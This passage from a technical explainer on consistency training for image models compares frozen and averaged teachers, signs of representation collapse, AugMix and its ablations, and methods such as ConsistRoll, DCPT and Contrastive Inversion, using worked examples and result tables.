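is exactly half the gradient of $D(z_1,z_2)$, so the two stop-gradients together change only the size of the step. Anyone who adds a second loss that pulls the clean output towards the corrupted one risks losing the protection in the same way. The one-directional version also failed without a predictor. NOPD has no predictor and still improved its models, but it starts from trained models and Chen and He started from random weights. A stop-gradient alone may be enough for a short run from a good starting point, but it is no guarantee.

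With a frozen teacher, a constant output no longer minimizes the loss. Suppose the teacher is certain of every answer and predicts each of ten classes equally often. The best constant output then assigns probability 0.1 to each class, and its forward KL divergence is $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, compared with zero for a student that copies the teacher. A falling loss now means the student is getting closer to a fixed reference. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) found that the loss of its video encoders correlated strongly with their accuracy on later tasks when the teacher was frozen, and contrasted this with averaged teachers.

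A frozen teacher has the disadvantage that it does not improve as the student learns. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), language models trained stably with a frozen teacher but had consistently weaker results, and training diverged when the student was its own teacher. An averaged teacher did best in that paper, but the fully synchronised teacher did best in NOPD's comparison.

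An averaged teacher follows the student slowly. After each step its weights become

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{student}},$$

often with $\beta=0.999$. The share of the original weights in this average is $\beta^n$ after $n$ updates, which is about half after 693 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from past versions of the student, including their errors.

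Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested what this does over long runs. They took a classifier trained on clean ImageNet images and kept training it, without labels, on a stream of corrupted ones. This is harder than ordinary consistency training because the teacher also sees only corrupted images. The table shows the student's accuracy with a consistency loss on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and on CCC, a stream of 7.5 million images.

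| Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass (%) | ImageNet-C, 20 passes (%) | CCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |

The two teachers look almost equally good after one pass, so a short test would have missed the problem. The frozen teacher prevented the decline, but the consistency loss probably contributed little to its gain over 18.0%. In the same paper, recomputing the network's normalization statistics for each batch, without any training, gave 31.4% over 20 passes.

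Sójka and colleagues also put frozen teachers into four published methods and ran them on five long streams with two batch sizes. Accuracy ended at least one point below the untrained model's in 21 of 40 cases with the original averaged teachers, and in three with frozen teachers. But freezing sometimes lowered accuracy a lot. Over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, CoTTA, one of the four methods, scored 52.8% with its averaged teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. When the researchers slowed CoTTA's averaging to $\beta=0.9999$, the averaged version was ahead of the frozen one after 20 passes but far behind it after 100.

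How often the teacher updates also matters. For object detection, *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 44.0% when the teacher updates at every step, 45.8% when it updates every half epoch and 46.2% when it is frozen. In *CAPE* (2026), which trains a model to predict the result of an action, an averaged teacher quickly led to collapse. *CAPE* suggests that the model learned to ignore the action and match the slowly moving target. A frozen teacher therefore seems the safer default, and an averaged one is worth trying if there are labelled images to check whether it does better.

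A fourth option lets the target move but ties it to the original model:

$$D\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\mathrm{sg}[f_\theta(x)]\big)+\mu\,D\big(f_\theta(x),f_0(x)\big).$$

Here $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the student is tied to it. Both terms are zero only if the student's output on both views matches the original's output on the clean image. A frozen teacher has the same ideal solution, but the two approaches differ when the student can't reach it. A small $\mu$ then lets the student's clean outputs drift, while a large one preserves the original's mistakes. For image encoders, $\mu$ is one of the main settings to tune.

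Such a tie to the original model can also be too weak. Sójka and colleagues tested PETAL and PeTTA, which penalize departures from the original model in other ways and also use averaged teachers. On CCC, the untrained model scored 16.8%. PETAL scored 0.5% with batches of 10 images and 13.1% with batches of 64, while PeTTA scored 13.7% and 13.4%, respectively.

Training can also directly penalize an encoder for producing embeddings that lack variety. *LeJEPA* (2025) adds a loss term on the distribution of the embeddings and trains without a separate teacher or a predictor. It reports that removing the teacher and predictor without adding such a term leaves an encoder at chance level. The term rules out constant embeddings, but it doesn't measure whether varied embeddings represent the right things.

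### Checking the answers against labels

A supervised term, like those in stability training and AugMix, penalizes constant answers because they are wrong on most labelled images. Zou and colleagues' method, ConsistRoll, builds the check against constant answers into the reward.

ConsistRoll trains vision-language models by reinforcement learning on 8,082 mathematics and logic questions with known answers. The model answers each question twice with the original picture and twice with a rotated copy, and the program pairs the answers. A correct answer earns 1 point. If both answers in a pair are correct and agree, each earns an extra $\lambda$ (0.5 by default). Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Rotation might change the answers to questions with words such as "left" or "clockwise", so a filter finds these questions and the program trains on them without rotation.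 The paired reward applies to the remaining questions, about 7,000.

If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of a correct answer on the original and altered views, the expected reward per answer is

$$\tfrac12(p_0+p_1)+\lambda\,p_0p_1.$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer earns no reward. The weight on improving $p_1$, the probability of a correct answer on the altered view, is $\tfrac12+\lambda p_0$, where $p_0$ is the same probability for the original view. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $p_0=0.9$, the weight is 0.95, compared with 0.5 when $p_0=0$. The method therefore pushes hardest for a correct answer on the altered view when the model already does well on the original. As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, two correct answers normally agree, so the extra reward is mostly for being right twice. The method needs the correct answer to every training question, so a team with only unlabelled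 images can't use it.

The next table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The hallucination tests check whether a model describes things the picture doesn't show.

| Training | Mathematics and logic | General questions | Hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 71.8 | 45.0 |
| Reward for correct answers, original pictures only | 50.6 | 67.8 | 46.3 |
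| Same reward, with rotated copies | 50.7 | 68.5 | 46.9 |
| Extra reward for agreement, right or wrong | 50.3 | 68.1 | – |
| ConsistRoll | 52.8 | 72.3 | 47.3 |
| ConsistRoll, noise instead of rotation | 52.0 | 70.4 | 45.2 |

Rewarding unchecked agreement did no better than giving no extra reward. The table omits the unchecked version's hallucination score because its three components all match ConsistRoll's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

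ConsistRoll scored 4.5 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on general questions, but mostly because ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered that score by 4 points. ConsistRoll finished only 0.5 above the untrained model. The gain of 2.5 points in mathematics and logic is more convincing, although the smaller 3-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4, of which 1.0 came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The default $\lambda$ of 0.5 was the best of seven values on these same benchmarks, so the results may be slightly inflated. Noise was the only change tested that counts as corruption in the usual sense. It helped less than rotation and lowered the hallucination score compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

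### Collapse and stable error

A model can avoid collapse and still make consistent errors. Suppose a ten-class classifier labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", on clean and corrupted views alike, and gets the other eight classes right. Its predictions on the two views always agree and are spread evenly over the classes, and its embeddings can remain varied. Its accuracy is 80%, but detecting the errors requires labels.

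A frozen teacher passes such an error on to the student unchanged. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) finds more generally that students trained to match a teacher tend to inherit its systematic bias. The paper proposes using the teacher to estimate the student's remaining errors instead, but this requires data with known answers.

A teacher that learns from the student can make an error worse. If a teacher gives a clean photograph of a cat the probabilities dog 0.55 and cat 0.45, a student that matches them becomes as unsure as the teacher. But if the program sets the target for the teacher's top class to 1, the student learns to be certain of "dog". An averaged teacher then picks up some of that certainty, and the next target is further from the truth. Using the full probabilities as the target avoids adding this certainty, but an averaged teacher can still pick up other errors from the student.

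*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examines this tendency in language models that learn from agreement with their own answers. Such training reinforces the model's most common initial answer, whether or not it is right. A bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the model's samples but lowered the accuracy of a single answer.

### Signs to watch during training

The consistency loss is a poor guide to accuracy when the teacher changes during training. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports a small experiment on handwritten digits in which, without a stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept dropping. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) describes a run with an averaged teacher in which the loss fell steadily while accuracy worsened sharply from around epoch 1,000. Matching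 the teacher became easier as both networks lost information.

The easiest check is a histogram of predicted classes, which requires only a fixed set of unlabeled images and a record of the model's predictions on them before training. In the ten-class example, the share of "frog" answers has already risen from 10% to 42% at the early stage, when agreement is 85% and looks healthy. For models that answer in words, the equivalent is to count how often each final answer appears.

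For embeddings, Chen and He scale each one to length 1 and compute the standard deviation of each entry across images. If the embeddings spread out evenly in all directions, the value is about $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ entries, or 0.022 for 2,048. In a full collapse it is zero. Embeddings that vary in only a few directions can still pass this check, so it helps to also track the effective rank $\rho$ from the previous section. Sójka and colleagues computed its exponential, $e^{\rho}$, on 150 images every 50 batches. With batches of 64, it dropped by about half or more in four of six collapses but declined only slightly in the other two, so a steady value doesn't rule out collapse.

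Measuring clean accuracy requires some labelled images that are not used in training. With 300 of them, a collapse is obvious but a loss of one or two points is not. Comparing the original and trained models' predictions on the same images gives more detail. Sójka and colleagues use the negative flip rate, which is the share of images that the original model got right and the trained one gets wrong. It can rise even when average accuracy holds steady, because improvements on other images offset the new errors.

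Agreement is informative only alongside accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a language model that learned from its own majority answers. Its answers came to agree much faster than those of a model trained on correct answers, but its accuracy did not improve to match. The definition of agreement also matters. Zou and colleagues report "rotation consistency" of 87.5% for the smaller ConsistRoll model and 84.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but they count a pair as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong, so a model that was always wrong would score 100%. Their count of answers that rotation turned from right to wrong is more useful. It fell from 65 to 43 out of 754 pairs.

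| State of the model | Consistency loss | Predicted classes | Embedding spread | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training works | Falls | Much as before | Much as before | Holds or rises |
| Full collapse | Near its minimum | One class dominates | Near zero | Near chance |
| Stable error | Falls | Often much as before | Often much as before | Limited by the teacher's errors |
| Divergence | Stays high | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Can be near chance |

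The table includes divergence because chance-level accuracy alone doesn't prove collapse, as Chen and He point out. If the loss is also high, training has failed to converge, and it makes more sense to try a lower learning rate before a different teacher.

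## Training a classifier to give the same probabilities on clean and altered images

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019, relies on a labelled loss to prevent collapse. It combines a way of altering images with a consistency loss over three predictions. Later researchers have kept one of these parts and changed or dropped the other, which helps show how much the consistency loss contributes beyond training on altered images alone.

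### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix uses simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it sideways or posterizing it (reducing the number of colour levels). A single operation adds little variety, and a long series can make the image unrecognisable. AugMix therefore blends several short series:

1. The program picks one to three operations at random, gives each a random strength where it has one, and applies them in turn. Such a series is called a chain.
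2. It applies three separate chains to the original image.
3. It averages the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
4. It blends that average with the original $x$, which gets a random share $m$:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x).$$

With the default settings, $m$ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If $m$ is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the final image and the three chains make up 30%, 18% and 12%. On average, the original makes up half of the final image, which helps keep the object recognisable.

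Hendrycks and colleagues started with the operations from an earlier augmentation method and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the picture) because they overlap with the ImageNet-C benchmark. They also added no noise or blur. The benchmark therefore tests the model on corruptions that were not used in training, but this doesn't settle how far the benefit extends to corruptions very different from the training operations. They warn that an operation can change an image's correct label, as when new colours make a bird look like another species.

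### The loss and a worked example

For each training image, the program makes two altered versions and runs the classifier on all three. If $p$ is the prediction on the clean image, $p'$ and $p''$ are the predictions on the altered ones, and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$-\ln p_y+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p,p',p'').$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and it uses the human label. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which needs no label. To calculate it, the program averages the three predictions and measures how far each one is from the average:

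$$M=\tfrac13(p+p'+p''),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|M)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\|M)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p''\|M)\big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 12, according to Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, who reuse the loss.

Here is the calculation for a classifier with only two classes and invented predictions.

| View | Fox | Dog | KL divergence from the mean |
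|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.092 |
| First altered | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second altered | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.081 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

The average of the three divergences is about 0.058 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and multiplying by 12 gives a penalty of about 0.69. If the picture shows a fox, the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.8\approx 0.22$, so the consistency penalty in this example is about three times the labelled term. The penalty is also bounded because the divergence among three predictions can't exceed $\ln 3\approx 1.10$, whereas a KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit.

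AugMix's loss has no stop-gradient, so the clean prediction moves too. In the example, the label pushes the clean view's raw score for "fox" up by 0.20, but the weighted divergence pushes it down by 0.63. The divergence also pushes the second altered view's fox score up by 0.78, but it doesn't push the first altered view's score because that prediction already equals the mean. This step would tend to make the classifier less confident about a clean picture it had classified correctly. Once the three predictions agree, the divergence stops pushing them and the label determines where they settle.

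Two altered images work better than one, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that a third adds little.

### Results and the contribution of each part

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. ImageNet-P contains short sequences in which a change such as brightness grows frame by frame. Its flip rate measures how often a classifier's prediction changes between neighbouring frames, relative to AlexNet's rate. Calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. Lower values are better in every row of the table.

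| Measure (%) | Ordinary training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Error on CIFAR-10-C, mean of four networks | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Error on CIFAR-100-C, mean of four networks | 55.6 | 38.3 |
| Calibration error on CIFAR-10-C, mean of four networks | 23.0 | 8.5 |
| mCE on ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 68.4 |
| Flip rate on ImageNet-P, ResNet-50 | 57.2 | 37.4 |
| Error on clean ImageNet images, ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 22.4 |

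On ImageNet-C, the score improved for all 15 corruptions, by 21 points for contrast and 18 for motion blur but only 7 for brightness. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a worse mCE here than in the tests by Hendrycks and Dietterich, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Longer training may explain part of the gain, because the AugMix network trained for 180 epochs (passes through the training set), twice the 90 that Hendrycks and colleagues used in their tests of AugMix's settings.

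Their ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, used a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR collections.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random operations, no blending | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random operations, no blending, with the divergence | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Blended chains with the divergence (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

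The blended images alone account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points by which AugMix reduces error on CIFAR-10-C (88%), and for 78% of the reduction on CIFAR-100-C. Adding the divergence reduces error by another 1.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.9 points on CIFAR-100-C. The comparison slightly favours the divergence, because AugMix processes three versions of each image per step and ordinary augmentation processes one.

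### Why the same images can teach more through a consistency loss

*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) mathematically compares labelled augmentation with a consistency loss for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs.

Suppose an input is irrelevant to the correct answer, but noise in a small training set has given it a weight $w$. The program copies each example, doubling that input and keeping the label. If the model has only that one input, training on the originals and the copies with their labels reduces the weight to $\tfrac35 w$ rather than zero, because the weight that best fits the doubled copies is $w/2$. Adding a squared penalty on the difference between the two predictions, instead of training on the copies' labels, reduces the weight to $w/(1+\lambda)$, which is $w/13$ for $\lambda=12$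 and approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows. If the copy reverses the input's sign instead of doubling it, training on the labelled copies already reduces the weight to zero, so the penalty has no advantage.

The general result has the same form. For $N$ examples with $d$ inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected extra error is

$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}\ \text{ with strict consistency},\qquad \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N}\ \text{ with labelled copies}.$$

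Here $d_{\text{aug}}$ is the number of directions that the alterations change, and $d' \ge 0$ depends on the choice of alterations. With 30 inputs, 50 examples, $\sigma=1$ and $d_{\text{aug}}=25$, strict consistency gives an extra error of 0.10, and labelled copies give $0.10+d'/50$.

The result assumes that alterations never change the right answer. If some do, requiring perfect agreement teaches the model something false, and a moderate $\lambda$ works better. In one such simulated example, the best value was 3.2. A deep classifier is far from linear, so the theory can't predict how much AugMix helps. But it does explain why a consistency loss can help even when every image has a label, and why the benefit depends on which alterations are used.

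### An alternative without the divergence

Kim, Choo and Song (2020) found in *Puzzle Mix* that using the same altered images differently can work better. Their method combines two training images into one. It measures saliency, meaning how strongly each region of an image affects the loss, then picks which regions of each image to show, moving some so that important parts don't cover one another. The label becomes a blend too, for instance 60% "fox" and 40% "boat".

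In one version, Kim and colleagues applied Puzzle Mix to pairs of AugMix images and left out the divergence. The table shows error rates for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, with 19 types of corruption.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.14 | 49.08 | 27.94 |
| AugMix with the divergence | 20.45 | 32.22 | 11.77 |
| Puzzle Mix | 15.95 | 42.46 | 26.51 |
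| Puzzle Mix on AugMix images | 16.50 | 29.91 | 13.41 |

Puzzle Mix on AugMix images has the lowest error on corrupted images, 2.31 points below AugMix. It also needs less computation, since finding the saliency takes one extra evaluation of the network per batch and AugMix's divergence takes two. But its advantage comes from better overall accuracy. Corruption raises its error by 13.41 points and AugMix's by only 11.77, so AugMix's answers depend less on corruption, even though more of them are wrong.

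The experiment also changes several things at once, including the labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence. Mixing different images doesn't always help, either. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with Mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels, error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. Puzzle Mix is still a strong alternative for a team that has labels and mainly wants the fewest errors on corrupted images, but it can't use unlabelled images because it needs labels to blend.

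### Harder mixtures

AugMix picks its blending weights at random, so many of its images become easy as the classifier learns. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) chooses the weights adversarially. It still picks the operations at random, but then adjusts $m$ and the $w_i$ over five or ten steps in the direction that most increases the classification loss. Training uses the label for both the clean image and this harder one, and applies the divergence to those two images and an ordinary AugMix image.

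Replacing AugMix with AugMax raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 89.0% to 90.7% for a Wide ResNet and from 89.1% to 92.1% for ResNeXt29, another convolutional network. On ImageNet-C, the same change raised a ResNet18's accuracy only from 34.6% to 35.0%, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 68.1% to 67.6%. On a single graphics card, an epoch took 2,669 seconds with ordinary training, 3,622 with AugMix and 5,264 with AugMax.

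AugMax also adds new normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values and treat clean and altered images separately. Ordinary AugMix with those layers reached 89.7% on the Wide ResNet, so the layers account for about 0.7 points of the 1.7-point gain and the harder mixtures account for the rest.

Making the altered images harder helps only up to a point. When Wang and colleagues also set the strength of the operations adversarially, such as the angle of a rotation, a ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C dropped to 38.7%, compared with 62.7% for AugMix and 48.5% for ordinary training.

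Their test of $\lambda$ is some of the most direct evidence on the consistency loss, because the network and the recipe for altering images stay the same and the altered images have labels throughout. The Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 88.9% with $\lambda=1$ to 90.7% with $\lambda=10$, a gain of 1.8 points, and was 90.3% with $\lambda=15$. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 95.9%. But for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, $\lambda=1$ worked better than the usual 10, so 12 is only a starting point.

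### The same loss on vision transformers

The experiments so far used convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from its first layer. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images, so it usually needs more data or stronger augmentation.

Umakantha and colleagues trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar size on ImageNet. They used several kinds of alteration, each with and without the divergence. The divergence raised the transformer's accuracy on clean images with every kind of alteration, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C by close to 5 points in many cases. It helped the ResNet-50 with some alterations and hurt it with others.

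Their best transformer on corrupted images used StyleAug, which gives an image some of the colours and textures of another image in the same batch. When trained with the divergence, it was more accurate on ImageNet-C than any of the ResNet-50 models, although the transformers were less accurate on clean images.

The runs with the divergence processed about three times as many images per batch of originals, so some of the transformer's gain may come from seeing more altered images. But both networks saw the extra images, so they don't by themselves explain why the transformer benefited more consistently. The consistency loss probably supplies some of the assumptions that a transformer lacks. A team training a convolutional network has more reason to test the loss before adopting it.

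### A detector for AI-generated images

Zhang, Ma and Cao (2026) still use this recipe in *EIB-Net*, training a detector for AI-generated images with cross-entropy and a Jensen-Shannon term weighted by 12. Other methods have changed the images or the loss. According to *Suppress and Diversify*, later augmentation methods extended the mixing to style, spatial changes and image frequencies. Wu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification*, compared two altered versions of each image and added a stop-gradient.

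Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, use a clean view and a corrupted one. Their method, DCPT, trains a detector that decides whether a picture is a photograph or the output of an image generator. The detector is a frozen DINOv2 encoder with a small trainable classifier on top. Half of the time, the program corrupts the second view with JPEG compression, blur or a reduction in resolution. The loss is

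$$\mathrm{CE}(p_c,y)+\mathrm{CE}(p_d,y)+0.5\,L_{\text{feat}}+0.1\,L_{\text{pred}}.$$

- $p_c$ and $p_d$ are the predictions on the clean and corrupted views, $y$ is the label, and CE is the cross-entropy.
- $L_{\text{feat}}$ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the encoder's two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way.
- $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the forward plus the reverse KL divergence between the two predictions, with a stop-gradient on the clean one.

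DCPT therefore uses labels on both views and relies on them more than AugMix does. These labels are easy to get for this task, because whoever assembles the training set knows which pictures came from a generator.

The test used 1,000 photographs and 9,000 pictures from nine generators. DCPT averaged 73.1% accuracy over eight corrupted conditions, compared with 64.0% for the baseline, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 85.3% compared with 86.2%. All eight conditions appeared among the training corruptions, so the result doesn't measure resistance to unseen corruptions.

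The ablation shows where the gain comes from. "JPEG accuracy" is the average over three strengths of compression, and guessing gives 50%.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | JPEG accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.2 | 54.1 |
| Feature term only | 84.6 | 70.7 |
| Prediction term only | 84.8 | 72.9 |
| Both terms (DCPT) | 85.3 | 71.1 |
| Both terms plus a branch for fine image detail | 78.1 | 57.6 |

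Yang, Hou and Yang credit both consistency terms for the gains, but according to their own equations, the feature term has no effect on the classifier. The encoder is frozen, so training doesn't change its embeddings, and the feature term is a fixed number for each pair of views. The "feature term only" version is therefore equivalent to training with labels on clean and corrupted views without any consistency loss, and it already provides 16.6 of the 18.8 points gained by the best version.

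By the same reasoning, "both terms" and "prediction term only" are the same method, yet their JPEG accuracy differs by 1.8 points. Unless the code doesn't match the equations, the difference is chance variation between training runs. The prediction term appears to improve accuracy by 2.2 points in one run and 0.4 in the other, but gains this small can't be distinguished from chance without repeated runs.

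Some of DCPT's gain may also come from a better threshold between "photograph" and "generated". On pictures reduced to a quarter of their resolution, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 68.0%, but the AUC, which measures how well the detector ranks generated pictures above photographs regardless of the threshold, rose only from 68.1% to 71.4%.

A stronger comparison would also train the baseline on corrupted images. *SAIDO* (2025) does this in its robustness tests, training every detector with JPEG compression and noise at a probability of 0.5. B-Free, the detector DCPT builds on, trains its whole encoder with ordinary labelled augmentation and no consistency loss. It averaged 82.5% over the same eight conditions, 9.4 points above DCPT, but it has far more trainable weights and combines five crops of each picture.

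### What the consistency term adds

When every training image has a label, most of the benefit comes from the altered images themselves. The AugMix and DCPT ablations show this, and *COD10K-C* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that outline camouflaged animals and objects. On corrupted images, the full method's average score for overlap with the correct outline was 0.632. It fell to 0.591 without corrupted training images and to 0.619 without the consistency loss and a related loss for uncertainty.

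The consistency loss typically adds a few more points, with the clearest evidence coming from AugMix on the CIFAR datasets and from vision transformers. To check this for a particular model, a team can train a baseline with labels on the same altered images, using the same number of images per step, and repeat both runs with several random seeds. A difference of one or two points between single runs may be due to chance.

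Consistency training can use unlabelled images, which labelled augmentation can't. A team with 5,000 labelled images and 95,000 unlabelled ones can compute the cross-entropy on the 5,000 and the consistency loss on all 100,000. The AugMix, AugMax and DCPT experiments used a label for every training image, so their results don't show how much the unlabelled images would help. On unlabelled images, AugMix's loss reduces to the divergence, which doesn't prevent collapse by itself, so a frozen teacher is a safer source of targets when labels are scarce.

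## Training an image encoder to recover its clean-image features

A student image encoder can learn to match the embedding that a frozen teacher produces from the clean view. The student starts as a copy of the teacher and processes only corrupted views. After training, it replaces the original encoder for corrupted images.

The student can match the clean image's embedding without recovering most of the lost detail, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers and its embedding usually has only several hundred.

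### Contrastive Inversion

Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*, applied this design to CLIP in a method known as Contrastive Inversion. Its loss is contrastive, meaning that it compares each student embedding with the targets for other images as well as with its own target. For image $i$ in a batch, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{K_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{K_{ij}/\tau}}=-\frac{K_{ii}}{\tau}+\ln\sum_j e^{K_{ij}/\tau}.$$

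- $K_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the student's embedding of corrupted image $i$ and the teacher's embedding of clean image $j$.
- $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 0.1. Lower values concentrate the loss on the most similar images.

The term $-K_{ii}/\tau$ pulls the student's embedding towards its own target, just as squared error does for embeddings of length 1. The logarithm of the sum pushes it away from the targets in the batch, most strongly from those it most resembles. Suppose a noisy image of a fox has a similarity of 0.8 with the clean fox, 0.7 with a clean dog and 0.2 with a clean boat. Their shares of the sum are then 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002, so the push away from the dog is about 150 times as strong as the push away from the boat.

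The frozen targets already prevent collapse, so pushing the features of different images apart mainly helps the student distinguish similar images. Ravula and colleagues compared five versions of the loss on images with 90% to 99% of the pixels masked (set to zero), and plain squared error gave the lowest accuracy.

The push can also move the student off its target. Ravula and colleagues prove that the contrastive loss is lowest at exactly the teacher's embeddings if those embeddings are spread out as evenly as possible. If two targets lie close together, the student can lower the loss by moving past its own target, away from the other target. This might help a new classifier separate the two images, but it could hurt a classifier built for the teacher's embeddings.

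If two images with different embeddings have the same corrupted view, the student can't recover both embeddings exactly, whatever the loss, because it gives one output for both images. With squared error, its best output is the average of the two embeddings.

Ravula and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 126,689 training images. They trained a separate student for each of eight settings: three levels of masking, three of Gaussian noise and two of blur. They then froze each student and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings of labelled, corrupted images. The next table shows accuracy for four of these settings. Noise strength is the standard deviation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

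| Encoder and classifier | Noise 0.1 (%) | Noise 0.5 (%) | 90% masked (%) | Strong blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained throughout on labelled corrupted images | 82.2 | 71.4 | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| Original CLIP, new linear classifier | 75.2 | 7.7 | 14.5 | 22.3 |
| Student, new linear classifier | 84.5 | 76.2 | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| Student, new linear classifier with 10% of the labels | 81.0 | 73.1 | 79.9 | 74.8 |
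| Student, classifier trained on the teacher's clean embeddings | 77.2 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 73.1 |

The student beat the ResNet-101 in all eight settings, using a tenth of the labels in seven of them. Part of this advantage comes from starting with CLIP, which had learned from far more images than the ResNet-101. But CLIP's original embeddings were almost useless under heavy corruption, so the student must have learned to handle corruption during the label-free step.

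The last row is the most direct test of whether the student recovers clean-image features. The classifier was trained only on the teacher's embeddings of clean images, yet it still worked on the student's embeddings of corrupted ones. Training a new classifier on corrupted images added 5 to 8 points, so the match was good but not exact. Reusing the existing classifier is useful when its training data is no longer available. A team that still has the labelled clean images can corrupt them and train a new classifier.

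Repairing the image first worked much worse. Under noise of 0.5, a clean-image classifier was right on 27.6% of images after a classical method had denoised them. With 90% of the pixels masked, it was right on 20.4% after another method had filled in the missing pixels. But neither repair method had learned from other photographs, so these results don't show how a modern restoration network would compare.

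The method's main weakness was corruptions it hadn't been trained on. Ravula and colleagues trained one student on a mixture of blur and noise and tested it on the 100-class part of ImageNet-C, including four extra corruptions. A ResNet-101 fine-tuned only on clean images was more accurate than the student on 13 of the 19 types. It scored 86.0% on brightness changes, compared with the student's 72.6%, and 77.8% on JPEG compression, compared with 61.1%. The student led on the four types of noise, but only by 1 to 4 points. The two encoders had different pretraining, which may explain some of the gap. Ravula and colleagues attribute the result to the fixed targets, which a student can't easily match when a new corruption changes its embedding in an unfamiliar way.

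### Distilling a vision transformer

Alexis and colleagues use the same design with a vision transformer from the DINO family and replace the contrastive loss with direct matching. Their transformer divides a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches. It outputs one embedding for each patch, called a patch token, and one for the whole image, called the class token. The student learns to match three things in the last layer.

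$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}=\lVert h_S-h_T\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}=\frac1{196}\sum_{p=1}^{196}\lVert h_S^p-h_T^p\rVert^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\sigma(A_T^k/2)\,\big\|\,\sigma(A_S^k/2)\big).$$

- $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the class tokens of the student and the teacher, and $h_S^p$ and $h_T^p$ are their tokens for patch $p$.
- $A^k$ is the attention map of head $k$, one of $K$ parallel parts of the layer. It lists how much weight the class token gives each patch.
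- $\sigma$ is the softmax function, and dividing by 2 makes its output more even.

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}+50\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$. Alexis and colleagues weighted the attention term by 50 because it is much smaller than the squared errors and would otherwise have little effect on training.

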